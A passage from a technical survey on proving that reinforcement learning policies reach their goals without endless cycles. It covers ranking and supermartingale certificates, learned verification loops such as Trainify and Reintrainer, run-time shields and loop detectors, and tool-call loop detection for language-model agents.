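The idea is older than reinforcement learning. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops et al., 2024) lists two classical uses of such functions: proving that program loops end and proving that controllers are stable. Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor, for example, repeatedly replaces the pair (a, b) with (b, a mod b) until b is 0. Since b is a non-negative whole number and falls by at least 1 each time, the loop must end.

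Control engineers use Lyapunov functions, which *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) defines as continuous functions that are 0 at the target state, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step from any other state. This rules out cycles, but the function need not fall by a fixed amount d at each step, so the system may keep approaching the target without ever reaching it. For example, if a robot halves its distance x to the target at every step, V = x is a Lyapunov function, but the robot never reaches the target.

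The engineer can fix this by making the goal a small region instead of a point. Suppose the robot has arrived once it is within 1 cm of the point. Outside that region, each step lowers x by at least 0.5 cm, so a robot that starts 1 metre away arrives within 200 steps. It actually takes 7, and a logarithm can prove that tighter bound. Let V be 1 + log₂(x/1 cm) outside the region and 0 inside. V starts at about 7.6 and falls by at least 1 per step, so the robot arrives within 7 steps.

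Long and colleagues also study a weaker condition that lets V rise at some steps. It requires a weighted average of V over the next M states to be below the current value, with weights that average at least 1. This still excludes cycles, because at the state in a cycle where V is lowest, no later value is lower, so the weighted average can't be lower either. With M = 4 and equal weights, the function 4 − c now works for the policy that turns back once. On the policy's first visit to cell 2, V is 2 and the next four values are 3, 2, 1 and 0, which average 1.5. However, the check has to follow the policy for four steps instead of one.

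### When transitions are random

In the slippery corridor, no V can fall at every step, because the agent may stay where it is. The engineer can ask for a fall on average instead:

E[V(s′)] ≤ V(s) − d

in every state outside the goal, where E is the expected value over the possible next states. Mathematicians call a random quantity a supermartingale if its expected next value is never above its current value, so a V of this kind is a ranking supermartingale.

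The agent then reaches the goal with probability 1, in at most V(s₀)/d steps on average. Each step before the goal lowers the expected value of V by at least d, and the total expected decrease can't exceed V(s₀) because V is never negative. If the agent had a positive chance of never reaching the goal, the expected number of steps would be infinite, which would contradict this bound.

If each move succeeds with probability 0.8, then 4 − c falls by 0.8 on average each time the agent tries to move right. The bound from cell 0 is 4/0.8 = 5 steps, which equals the true average. If moves never slip but the policy moves right from cell 2 only one time in ten, 4 − c rises on average from 2 to 2.8, so it does not work as V. The expected times to arrival from cells 0 to 4, which are 22, 21, 20, 1 and 0, do work, since the average after one step from cell 2 is 0.9 × 21 + 0.1 × 1 = 19, one less than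 20.

The bound of 20 steps on average guarantees only that the agent in cell 2 has at least a 95% chance of arriving before step 400, although it actually needs just 58 steps to reach that probability.

If each move has a 1% chance of permanently jamming the wheels, no ranking supermartingale exists, because the agent doesn't arrive with probability 1. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced a certificate for such cases. It proves that the agent reaches the goal without first entering an unsafe state, with probability at least p. Besides being non-negative, this reach-avoid supermartingale must meet three conditions:

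- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
- V falls by at least a fixed amount on average in every state outside the goal where V is at most 1/(1 − p).

The proof uses the standard result that a non-negative supermartingale starting at 1 or below has a chance of at most 1/λ of ever reaching λ. With λ = 1/(1 − p), the chance that V ever reaches λ is at most 1 − p. In runs where V stays below λ, it keeps falling on average, so the agent must eventually reach the goal.

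For the jamming corridor with p = 0.95, V must be at least 20 in the jammed state. Values of about 0.99, 0.74, 0.50 and 0.25 in cells 0 to 3, and 0 at the goal, meet all the conditions, with V falling by an average of 0.05 per step. In cell 3, for example, V is about 0.25 and its expected next value is 0.01 × 20 = 0.2. No V can prove p = 0.97, because the agent succeeds only about 96% of the time.

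With probability up to 1 − p, the agent may still enter states where V exceeds 1/(1 − p). V doesn't have to fall there, so the agent may cycle indefinitely. To rule this out, the engineer has to drop the unsafe states from the requirement, set p to 1, and show that V falls on average in every state outside the goal. Žikelić and colleagues note that their certificate then reduces to a ranking supermartingale. The engineer would have to prove safety separately.

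### Learning V and checking it

It is usually not possible to guess V for a robot with a neural policy, so Žikelić and colleagues train a second neural network to represent it, in a loop that alternates between learning and checking.

```
train a policy with PPO
choose a grid of states and collect its points
repeat until time runs out:
    train V (and usually the policy) to meet
        the conditions at the collected points
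    check the conditions over the whole state space
    if they hold: return the policy, with V as the proof
    add the points where they fail to the collection
    refine the grid
return "unknown"
```

In the training step, the program estimates the expected next value of V by averaging over a sample of possible next states. It adds a loss wherever this average is not below the current value of V by the required margin, and further losses where V is too high in a starting state or too low in an unsafe one. The first loss resembles a cycle penalty, since both push the policy towards progress. The program also needs the checking step, because a low loss at the collected points does not prove that V meets these conditions in the states between them.

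That step uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change. If V has the constant L_V, moving the input by a distance τ changes V by at most L_V τ. Let L_f be the constant of the environment's dynamics and L_π that of the policy. When the state moves by τ, the action moves by at most L_π τ, and the next state by at most L_f(1 + L_π)τ. The difference between V now and V after the step therefore changes by at most Kτ, where

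K = L_V(L_f(1 + L_π) + 1).

If every state lies within τ of a grid point, and V falls on average by more than Kτ at every grid point, then V falls on average at every state. With L_V = 2, L_f = 1 and L_π = 3, K is 10, so on a grid with τ = 0.01 the average fall must be more than 0.1. To bound the expected value of V, the program divides the range of the random disturbance into intervals, calculates the highest possible V for each, and weights the results by the intervals' probabilities.

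This makes steep functions take a lot of computation to check, so the training step adds a loss term that penalizes large Lipschitz constants. Badings and colleagues also reduce computation by refining the grid only around points where a finer grid could remove the violation. At other points, the violation already shows that V is wrong, so the program returns those points to the learner.

The Lipschitz method doesn't apply to the Turtlebot's policy, which chooses one of three actions. A tiny change in a sensor reading can switch the action from left to right, so the policy has no Lipschitz constant. A solver can handle these switches by treating each action as a separate case. Given a query that combines the policy, the dynamics and two copies of V, it searches for a state outside the goal from which V doesn't fall by at least d.

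*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark for this type of check, in which solvers must prove that a learned Lyapunov function V decreases under a neural controller for a simulated drone. Each query covers a ring of states where V lies between two values. The drone's equations contain sines and cosines, which the benchmark replaces with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. A proof therefore applies to the approximated equations, and carries over to the original ones only if someone also bounds the approximation error.

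### From 90% to 99.9999%

In 2022, Žikelić and colleagues tested their loop on three tasks with two state variables each and a limit of three hours. The highest probabilities they could prove were 93.3% for a simple linear system, 92.1% for balancing a pendulum and 90.4% for avoiding obstacles. A simpler method, which first proved arrival and then calculated a safety bound, gave 83.4% and 47.9% on the first two tasks and no result on the third.

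Higher probabilities were difficult because of the threshold 1/(1 − p). For p = 0.999999, V has to rise from at most 1 in the starting states to at least 1,000,000 in the unsafe ones, which makes it so steep that it requires a very fine grid. Badings and colleagues instead trained the network to represent the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to about 13.8, and calculated tighter Lipschitz constants. On the same three tasks and a harder version of the linear one, they proved a probability of 99.9999%, with average times of 42 to 175 seconds.

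| Year | Method | Task | State variables | Proved probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Žikelić and colleagues | Three tasks | 2 | 90.4–93.3% | 3-hour limit |
| 2024 | Badings and colleagues | Four tasks | 2 | 99.9999% | 42–175 s |
| 2024 | Badings and colleagues | Triple integrator | 3 | 99.9999% | 454 s |
| 2024 | Badings and colleagues | Planar robot | 3 | 99.99% | 400 s |
| 2024 | Badings and colleagues | Preliminary test | 4 | 99.99% | up to 90 min |

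The test with four state variables succeeded for only 5 of 10 random seeds. All the runs from 2024 used a powerful graphics card and networks with three hidden layers of 128 neurons.

The loop can also fail to find a proof when a route is long. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that must cross a nine-room building without touching the walls. The loop found no proof for the whole route, so they split it into shorter parts, each with its own policy and certificate. Each part ends in a small region where the next begins. The route that worked has three parts, with proved success probabilities of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%. Multiplied together, these guarantee only a 33% chance of completing the route, and each part took up to four hours of computing. The agent never hit a wall in the simulated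 runs shown in the paper, so the true success rate may be much higher.

The compositional paper also improves the probability bound. If V shrinks on average to q times its value at each step, and the agent can't reach an unsafe state in fewer than N steps, the probability of failure is at most q^N/λ instead of 1/λ. With q = 0.99, λ = 100 and N of about 200, the guaranteed probability of avoiding failure rises from 99% to 99.87%.

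*Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) extends the method to systems that change continuously instead of in steps, and demonstrates it on a pendulum with a neural controller. *VeRecycle* (2025) still describes learning from counterexamples as the state of the art for such certificates, and addresses how to reuse a certificate after the system changes. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) lets V depend on the time step as well as the state. This is more flexible, but the number of unknowns grows with the number of steps.

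### The value function as a candidate

Training often produces a function that already measures progress, an estimate of the policy's expected remaining cost J. If each step costs at least c and there is no discounting, J falls by at least c per step on average. The exact J is therefore a ranking function for any policy that reaches the goal at a finite expected cost. The learned estimate also works if its errors are below c/2 everywhere, as with the optimal cost-to-go earlier.

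Discounting can spoil this. For a deterministic policy, J(s) = k + γJ(s′), where k is the cost of the step, and so

J(s′) − J(s) = [(1 − γ)J(s) − k]/γ.

J rises whenever the step's penalty is less than (1 − γ)J(s). For example, the door adds 120 to a step penalty of 1. With γ = 0.99, J is 121 right in front of the door and 1 + 0.99 × 121 = 120.79 one step earlier, so J rises as the agent approaches the door, even if the policy always goes through. Without discounting, J would fall from 122 to 121.

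Long and colleagues repair this by adding a correction term to the value function. Their example is a system in which the next state is 2x + u, where x is the state and u the action, and each step costs x² + u². The optimal policy brings x to 0 only if γ is above 1/3. At exactly 1/3, future costs count for so little that the policy leaves x where it is. An earlier method with a correction term could prove convergence only for γ above 0.809. Averaging over two steps lowered this limit to 0.623, and longer averages brought it close to 1/3. At γ = 0.5, the policy shrinks x by about 28% per step, but neither the earlier method nor two-step averaging can prove that x converges to 0.

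For neural policies, Long and colleagues train a second network as the correction term. They report certifying policies on two standard collections of control tasks, Gymnasium and the DeepMind Control Suite, and describe this evidence as empirical. When they trained the policy and certificate together, the formally verified regions from which the system converges were also larger than with the usual one-step condition.

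Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, choose the reward so that no correction is necessary. The agent earns 1 at every step in a good state and nothing elsewhere. Let U(s) be its expected discounted return, which can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), and define

W(s) = 1/(1 − γ) − U(s).

They prove that W falls by at least a fixed amount on average in every state that isn't good, if the policy reaches a good state with probability 1 and the expected time to get there has an upper limit. In the corridor with γ = 0.99, an agent that moves right and then stays at the goal has W values of 3.94, 2.97, 1.99, 1 and 0. The smallest fall is 0.97, so the agent needs at most 3.94/0.97 steps to reach the goal, which rounds down to 4.

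The guarantee weakens with distance from the goal. At 500 steps away, W falls by only 0.0066 per step, and the bound is about 15,000 steps. An estimate of W, which is on a scale from 0 to 100, would need errors below 0.0033 there.

Abate and colleagues tested the idea on a slippery maze of 20 × 20 cells with eight different requirements. For each, they computed W exactly for a policy that meets the requirement and for one that doesn't. The check passed all eight correct policies and rejected all eight incorrect ones, in agreement with PRISM. In a maze this small, the search for closed components gives the same answer more directly. The check would be useful in continuous spaces, where a network has to approximate W, but Abate and colleagues leave those experiments to future work.

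An engineer who reuses a value network should also check which policy's returns it estimates. PPO's value network is trained on a policy that samples its actions, so its values may not show the same progress if the policy instead always takes the most likely action.

### When no V turns up

A ranking function proves progress, but failing to find one isn't evidence of a cycle. In a second experiment from 2022, Žikelić and colleagues trained policies only briefly, then kept them fixed and trained V alone, and found no certificate for any of the three tasks. When they let the loop change the policy too, it proved 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for obstacle avoidance, but still proved nothing for the pendulum. The fixed policies may have been bad, or the loop may have failed to find a V that existed. To find out which, an engineer would have to look for an actual cycle.

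The successful results also concern a policy that the loop has altered, so someone who needs to check a policy already in use can't rely on them. The altered policy may earn less reward than the original, because the loop trains it to meet the conditions on V.

A certificate needs a model of the environment that predicts, or at least bounds, the next state, whereas a cycle penalty needs only a simulator the agent can act in. The Lipschitz method also needs the constant L_f and the probability distribution of the disturbances. Without a map, Amir and colleagues couldn't have checked whether any V falls when the Turtlebot drives forward. The robot's distance to its target wouldn't work as V in any case, because turning on the spot leaves that distance unchanged and driving round a wall increases it.

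Marzari and colleagues observe that learned certificates move the verification problem to the certificate V, which is itself a neural network and has to be verified. A grid with 100 values per variable has 10,000 points for two variables, 100 million for four, and 10¹⁸ for the Turtlebot's nine inputs.

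## Combining training, verification and run-time checks

Penalizing cycles during training makes them rarer but doesn't rule any out, and a proof that they are absent can take hours to find or never be found. Engineers can combine the two methods, then add a program that checks for cycles after deployment.

```
check the reward for cycles that pay
train several policies with a cycle penalty
for each policy, starting with the cheapest check:
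    discard it if the verifier finds a violation
    set it aside if the verifier runs out of time
if a policy passes every check:
    deploy it with run-time checks
otherwise:
    retrain on the counterexamples, or repair a policy,
    and run every check again
```

### Selecting or repairing a policy

Running the fastest checks first saves time, because the engineer then runs the slow multi-step queries only on policies that pass the one-step checks. The engineer may need a large pool of trained policies, since only 2 of the 780 Turtlebot policies passed all six checks.

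A large pool of policies makes test results misleading. If 780 policies each succeed in 96% of runs and the engineer tests each one 100 times, about 13 will have a perfect score by luck, and choosing one of them gains nothing. A proof doesn't become weaker when the pool grows, because it covers every permitted case.

If no policy passes, the engineer can try to repair one. In a corridor policy stored as a table, the engineer can change the entry for cell 2 from "left" to "right". A neural network has no separate entry for cell 2, so the engineer has to retrain it or add a rule that overrides it, such as "in cell 2, move right". If the engineer adds a rule, the next check must cover the network and the rule together.

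### Trainify

*Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) puts the verifier inside the training loop. It divides the state space into boxes, each with a range of values for every variable. The network receives the limits of the box instead of the exact state, so it chooses the same action everywhere in the box. The verifier can therefore run the network once per box without analysing its weights.

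One task is the mountain car, which has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. One box of states covers positions from 0 to 0.2 and velocities from 0 to 0.02. The next position is the old position plus the velocity, so it lies between 0 and 0.22. The program also calculates the range of the next velocity, then draws an arrow to every box that overlaps both ranges. A model checker tests whether every path through the resulting graph reaches the hilltop.

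If some paths don't meet the requirement, the program halves the boxes where they fail it and resumes training. The example box becomes two, with positions from 0 to 0.1 and from 0.1 to 0.2. The program halves only the variables that the requirement mentions, because halving all n variables would replace each box with 2ⁿ smaller ones. It uses counterexamples to make the boxes finer, not as training examples of wrong actions. Jin and colleagues don't check whether a real run can reach a failing box, so false alarms also lead to splits and extra rounds of training.

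For large problems, the program can simplify the graph by dropping variables that the requirement doesn't mention. Jin and colleagues state as a theorem that a requirement holds in the full graph if it holds in the simplified one. But the simplified graph may not show progress that the full one does. If velocity were dropped, for example, the mountain car's useful rocking would look like an endless cycle.

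Trainify proved all 16 combinations of network and requirement tested on six small control tasks. For policies from ordinary training, another verifier, Verisig 2.0, proved eight combinations, gave no verdict on two and didn't support the other six. The two without a verdict concerned reaching a target, and simulations showed that those policies sometimes missed it. For the mountain car with the larger network, checking that it reaches the hilltop took 29 seconds per round with Trainify and 3,709 seconds with Verisig. Average rewards were about the same for Trainify and ordinary training.

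Jin and colleagues don't prove that the loop ends. Suppose an agent on a line from 0 to 1 must move right below 1/3 and left above it. Repeated halving never puts a boundary exactly at 1/3, so one box always contains positions that need different actions, and the loop runs forever. It also runs forever if no policy can meet the requirement, so the engineer needs to set a time limit.

### Reintrainer

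Yang and colleagues built Reintrainer, a training loop based on their verifier, Reinfier. The loop uses Reinfier to measure how far the policy is from meeting the requirement. The network keeps its ordinary inputs, so the finished policy doesn't have to look up boxes.

Suppose the output must be above 0 whenever the input is above 0. If the verifier finds a violation, the program searches for the strictest version of the requirement that the policy meets. If the output is only certain to stay above −5, the gap is 5. More training that raises this limit to −2 reduces the gap to 2.

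The program subtracts a penalty for each violation, scaled by the gap. In one experiment, the scaling factor was 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), which is 0.99 for a gap of 5, 0.88 for a gap of 2 and 0.5 for a gap of 0. The penalty also depends on how far the state is inside the region where the requirement applies. For example, the mountain car must not accelerate left when it is already moving right at high speed between positions −0.6 and −0.4. The penalty for breaking this rule is larger at −0.5 than at −0.41, where a small change of position would take the car out of the region.

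For requirements that span several steps, the program passes part of the penalty back to earlier steps. If training episodes contain few violations but the verifier still finds one, the program adds counterexamples to the training data.

Yang and colleagues argue that these penalties leave the optimal policy unchanged because the penalties approximate potential-based shaping. They drop one term because they consider it small, and they treat the penalty as a function of the state, although it applies only when the action breaks the rule. If their claim is right, the penalties can't remove a cycle that is optimal under the reward.

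Reintrainer was compared with Trainify and ordinary training on the same six tasks, one of them with two network sizes. Reintrainer's policies met the requirement in all seven cases, while the other two methods failed in four, all involving safety requirements. Only two requirements were about reaching a target, and policies from all three methods met both, so the comparison doesn't show that Reintrainer removes endless cycles. Reintrainer also took longer than ordinary training, for example 878 seconds instead of 197 for the mountain car. As with Trainify, there is no proof that its loop of training and verification ends.

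Yang and colleagues also used Reinfier to recheck whiRL's published results for Aurora. The five-step proof described earlier concerned the requirement that Aurora eventually lower its rate if it keeps sending data at least twice as fast as the data arrives. Reinfier found a violation of this requirement. whiRL's developers confirmed a mistake, which Yang and colleagues attribute to how the property was encoded. In their search, the requirement held only when Aurora sent data about 50 times as fast as it arrived. The earlier proof therefore needs a new check before anyone relies on it.

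### Training from the states where a policy fails

An engineer without a formal model can still look for bad states in a simulator. *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs* (Eniser, Lin and colleagues, 2025) does this with fuzz testing, in which a program generates many varied test cases. Each case is a pair of states, one easier than the other, such as the same scene with and without an obstacle. Any solution to the harder state also works in the easier one. The program runs the policy from both states a fixed number of times and records the easier state as a bug if the policy earns less there in every paired run. The Turtlebot that turned endlessly until someone added an obstacle beside it would fail this test.

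The program repeats the test after every 2% of training and starts some of the following episodes from the recorded states. The share of episodes that start this way is α(1 − Δ), where Δ measures how much the reward changes from one episode to the next. Five of the six tasks use α = 0.5, so at least half of their episodes start normally. The program chooses a recorded state more often if it fails repeatedly. In the corridor where every run began in cell 3, this method could give the agent experience of cell 2.

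Eniser and colleagues found that training from bug states led to clearly fewer bugs in two tasks (landing a spacecraft and driving on a highway), slightly fewer in two others, and mixed results in the last two. It also produced high-reward policies slightly less often. They suggest that when training is unstable, a policy may forget how to solve the task from its normal starting states.

The test can miss cycles. If a robot gets stuck both with and without the obstacle, it earns the same reward in both states and the program records nothing.

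### Building a wanted cycle from verified parts

An agent on patrol should repeat its route forever, so the engineer has to prove that each lap leads to another. *Deductive Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Infinite Horizon Tasks* (Wang and Zhu, 2025) divides such a task into subtasks, each with a region where the agent starts, a region it must reach and a limit on the number of steps. In one example, an agent must keep circling through four rooms without touching the walls.

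The program trains a neural network for each subtask, then fits a simpler controller to it. At each time step t, this controller calculates the action as w(t)·s + b(t), where s is the state and w(t) and b(t) are learned numbers. The program adjusts these numbers so that the controller acts much like the network while meeting the subtask's requirements. To check the requirements, a verifier computes a region containing every state the agent could reach. The resulting proof covers the simpler controllers, not the original networks. In the four-room example, one of the networks hit a wall, but the controller that replaced it passed the check.

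The last subtask must end inside the region where the first one begins. The agent can then start another lap, and the same proof applies. The sum of the subtasks' step limits bounds the length of a lap.

Even a small constant risk of failure per lap would eventually end a patrol, so Wang and Zhu require every run to succeed under a known model with bounded disturbances. They proved this for eight tasks, including one in which a simulated flying robot circulates between three positions. Their method needed fewer training steps than five other methods, including CyclER, on every task but one.

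### Why retraining requires a new check

Correcting a network's action in one state can create a cycle elsewhere, because its weights affect its actions in many states. For example, if the goal of the five-cell corridor is moved to cell 2, the agent could choose its direction by calculating a score b + wx, where x is its cell number. It moves right if the score is positive and left if it is negative. With b = 0.5 and w = −0.6, the agent moves back and forth between cells 0 and 1.

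Retraining on cell 1 raises b and w by the same amount, because x is 1 there. Suppose both rise by 0.4.

| Score | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: 0.5 − 0.6x | right | left | left | left |
| After: 0.9 − 0.2x | right | right | right | right |

The agent now reaches the goal from cells 0 and 1, but from cell 3 it walks to the end of the corridor and pushes against the wall forever. An update of 0.1 would have corrected cell 1 without this side effect. Retesting only the old counterexample wouldn't distinguish the two updates.

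Eniser and colleagues repeat their tests during training because an update can make the policy fail in a state it used to handle. Old counterexamples are still useful as a quick test before the slow verifier runs. Rounding a network's weights to fit a smaller chip also produces a new policy, which needs its own check.

### What run-time checks guarantee

Run-time checks handle cycles that training and verification have missed. They differ in how much they guarantee.

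| Measure | Guarantee | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Step limit | The episode ends | Stops a slow run that would have succeeded |
| Repeated-state check | Finds every endless cycle, if the system is deterministic and finite and the record holds the full state | Mistakes a return with different memory for a cycle |
| Random actions | A way out with some probability, if one exists | May choose a dangerous action |
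| Fallback controller | Arrival, if there is a proof from every handover state | May return control to a policy that cycles again |
| Shield | The requirement holds in the shield's model | The model may be wrong, or the requirement may allow cycles |

For example, a limit of 20 steps would stop about 35% of runs that start in cell 2 under the random policy that moves right from that cell one time in ten. Ending the episode must also be safe, since a robot that stops in a doorway may block everyone else.

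The agent may need to take several random steps in a row to escape a cycle. In the corridor with the wrong arrow in cell 2, a single random step from cell 1 can't get the agent past cell 2, where the policy turns it back. Two random steps take it out of the cycle with probability 1/4, whether it starts in cell 1 or cell 2. After ten independent attempts, the chance of escape is about 94%. Random steps can't help if the goal is unreachable, for example because the only door to it is locked.

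A fallback controller can guarantee arrival if it keeps control until the agent reaches the goal. Suppose the learned policy runs for ten steps in the corridor before a simple program takes over and always moves right. The agent then arrives within 14 steps. If the program instead returned control to the learned policy in cell 1, the same cycle would begin again.

A shield checks each action before the agent takes it and replaces actions that would break a requirement. Jin and colleagues note that shields usually need a set of safe states in advance, which can take a lot of computation to find, and that they cover only safety properties. Reaching the goal within N steps is a safety property, so a shield can enforce it by allowing an action only if enough steps remain to reach the goal afterwards.

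An agent following the corridor policy with the wrong arrow starts in cell 0 with a limit of six steps. It reaches cell 2 with four steps left. The shield lets it turn back, because it can still reach the goal from cell 1 in the three steps that would remain. When the agent returns to cell 2, it has two steps left, so the shield makes it move right, and it reaches the goal on time. This shield needs a correct map of distances to the goal. If the real corridor has an obstacle that the map leaves out, the guarantee no longer applies.

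A shield that only prevents collisions may cause cycles. Suppose it replaces a forward move near an obstacle with a left turn, and the policy responds with a right turn. The robot is again facing the obstacle and will repeat both turns. Using the Turtlebot's training rules as a shield would cause a different problem. After seven left turns, the rules forbid turning in either direction, so the robot could only drive forward, even towards a wall. The engineer should therefore verify the policy and shield together.

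### A detector for short loops

Howard proposes a detector for what he calls perseveration loops, short sequences of positions that repeat without progress. The detector stores recent positions in a ring buffer, a fixed-length list in which each new entry replaces the oldest. It raises an alarm if the positions keep repeating with a short period, such as 2 or 3 steps. In the version below, the buffer length of nine and the reset after progress are illustrative choices.

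```
at every step:
    if the robot has just made progress, empty the buffer
    add the current position, keeping only the latest 9
    for P = 2 and P = 3:
        if the buffer is full, its positions are not all equal,
        and each one matches the position P steps earlier:
            report a loop of period P
```

In the corridor with the wrong arrow, an agent that starts in cell 0 triggers the alarm on step 9. A check for repeated states would find the cycle on step 3, when the agent returns to cell 1. Waiting longer lets the detector ignore a single turn back, such as the one made by the policy with one bit of memory.

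The detector misses a loop around a block of four cells, which has period 4. It also misses the irregular movement between cells 1 and 2 when the floor is slippery. If it records only position, it can't detect a Turtlebot turning on the spot. If it also records heading, it can detect back-and-forth turns, which have period 2, but a full turn has period 12. The buffer would need at least 24 entries to hold two full turns, and the alarm would come later.

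Desired repetition can trigger false alarms. For example, a cleaning robot may have to move back and forth over the same stain. Emptying the buffer whenever the robot removes some dirt prevents the false alarm, if the robot can measure this progress.

After an alarm, the engineer can apply Howard's penalty for undoing the last move, or require the agent to keep its direction unless another is clearly better. In Howard's two-cell example, the penalty must exceed 0.3, the difference in fear between going back and taking the next-best exit.

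Howard warns that such fixes may not correct the underlying fault. He describes a drive in the Czech Republic during which a satellite navigation system repeatedly sent the car back to a closed motorway. The system needed to record that the road was closed. A detector for two- or three-step loops wouldn't catch a loop that long, and a ban on immediate U-turns wouldn't prevent it.

### Language-model agents

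It isn't yet practical to prove that a language-model agent's whole policy is free of undesired cycles. Detecting cycles at run time is easier because these agents usually act through separate tool calls, which a program can record and compare.

An agent that reads its whole history is in a new state after every call, so the program can't detect a loop by waiting for the full state to repeat. *DeLoop* avoids this problem by comparing the call, its arguments and its result. But this rule misses loops in which the agent keeps rewording the same search, and it may interrupt an agent that is right to keep checking whether a long calculation has finished.

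The engineer can allow a few identical calls, require a delay between status checks and count a new result as progress. If the agent still repeats itself, the program can block the call, show the agent a record of its earlier attempts or ask a person to take over. None of these guarantees that the agent will complete the task.

A limit on calls guarantees that the run ends, as long as the surrounding program enforces the limit and each call has its own time limit. The program is ordinary software, so an engineer can verify that it never allows more than, say, 50 calls, even though the language model is too large to verify.

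### Acceptance checklist

Before deployment, the engineer should record what was checked and what will happen if the policy still gets stuck. The example is for a policy that always moves right in the five-cell corridor.

| Item | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The exact requirement, including what counts as progress | The agent reaches cell 4 within 6 steps |
| Model | Every assumption about the environment, and the evidence for it | Moves never slip; logs of 1,000 real moves contain no slips |
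| Starting states | Every state from which the agent may start, including after a restart | Cells 0 to 3 |
| Result | The verdict for each query and the exact version of the policy | Proved from all four cells for the deployed version |
| Time-outs | Every query without an answer, counted as not passed | None |
| Run-time fallback | What triggers it, what it does and what it guarantees | After 6 steps, the agent stops and calls for help; this ends the run but doesn't guarantee arrival |
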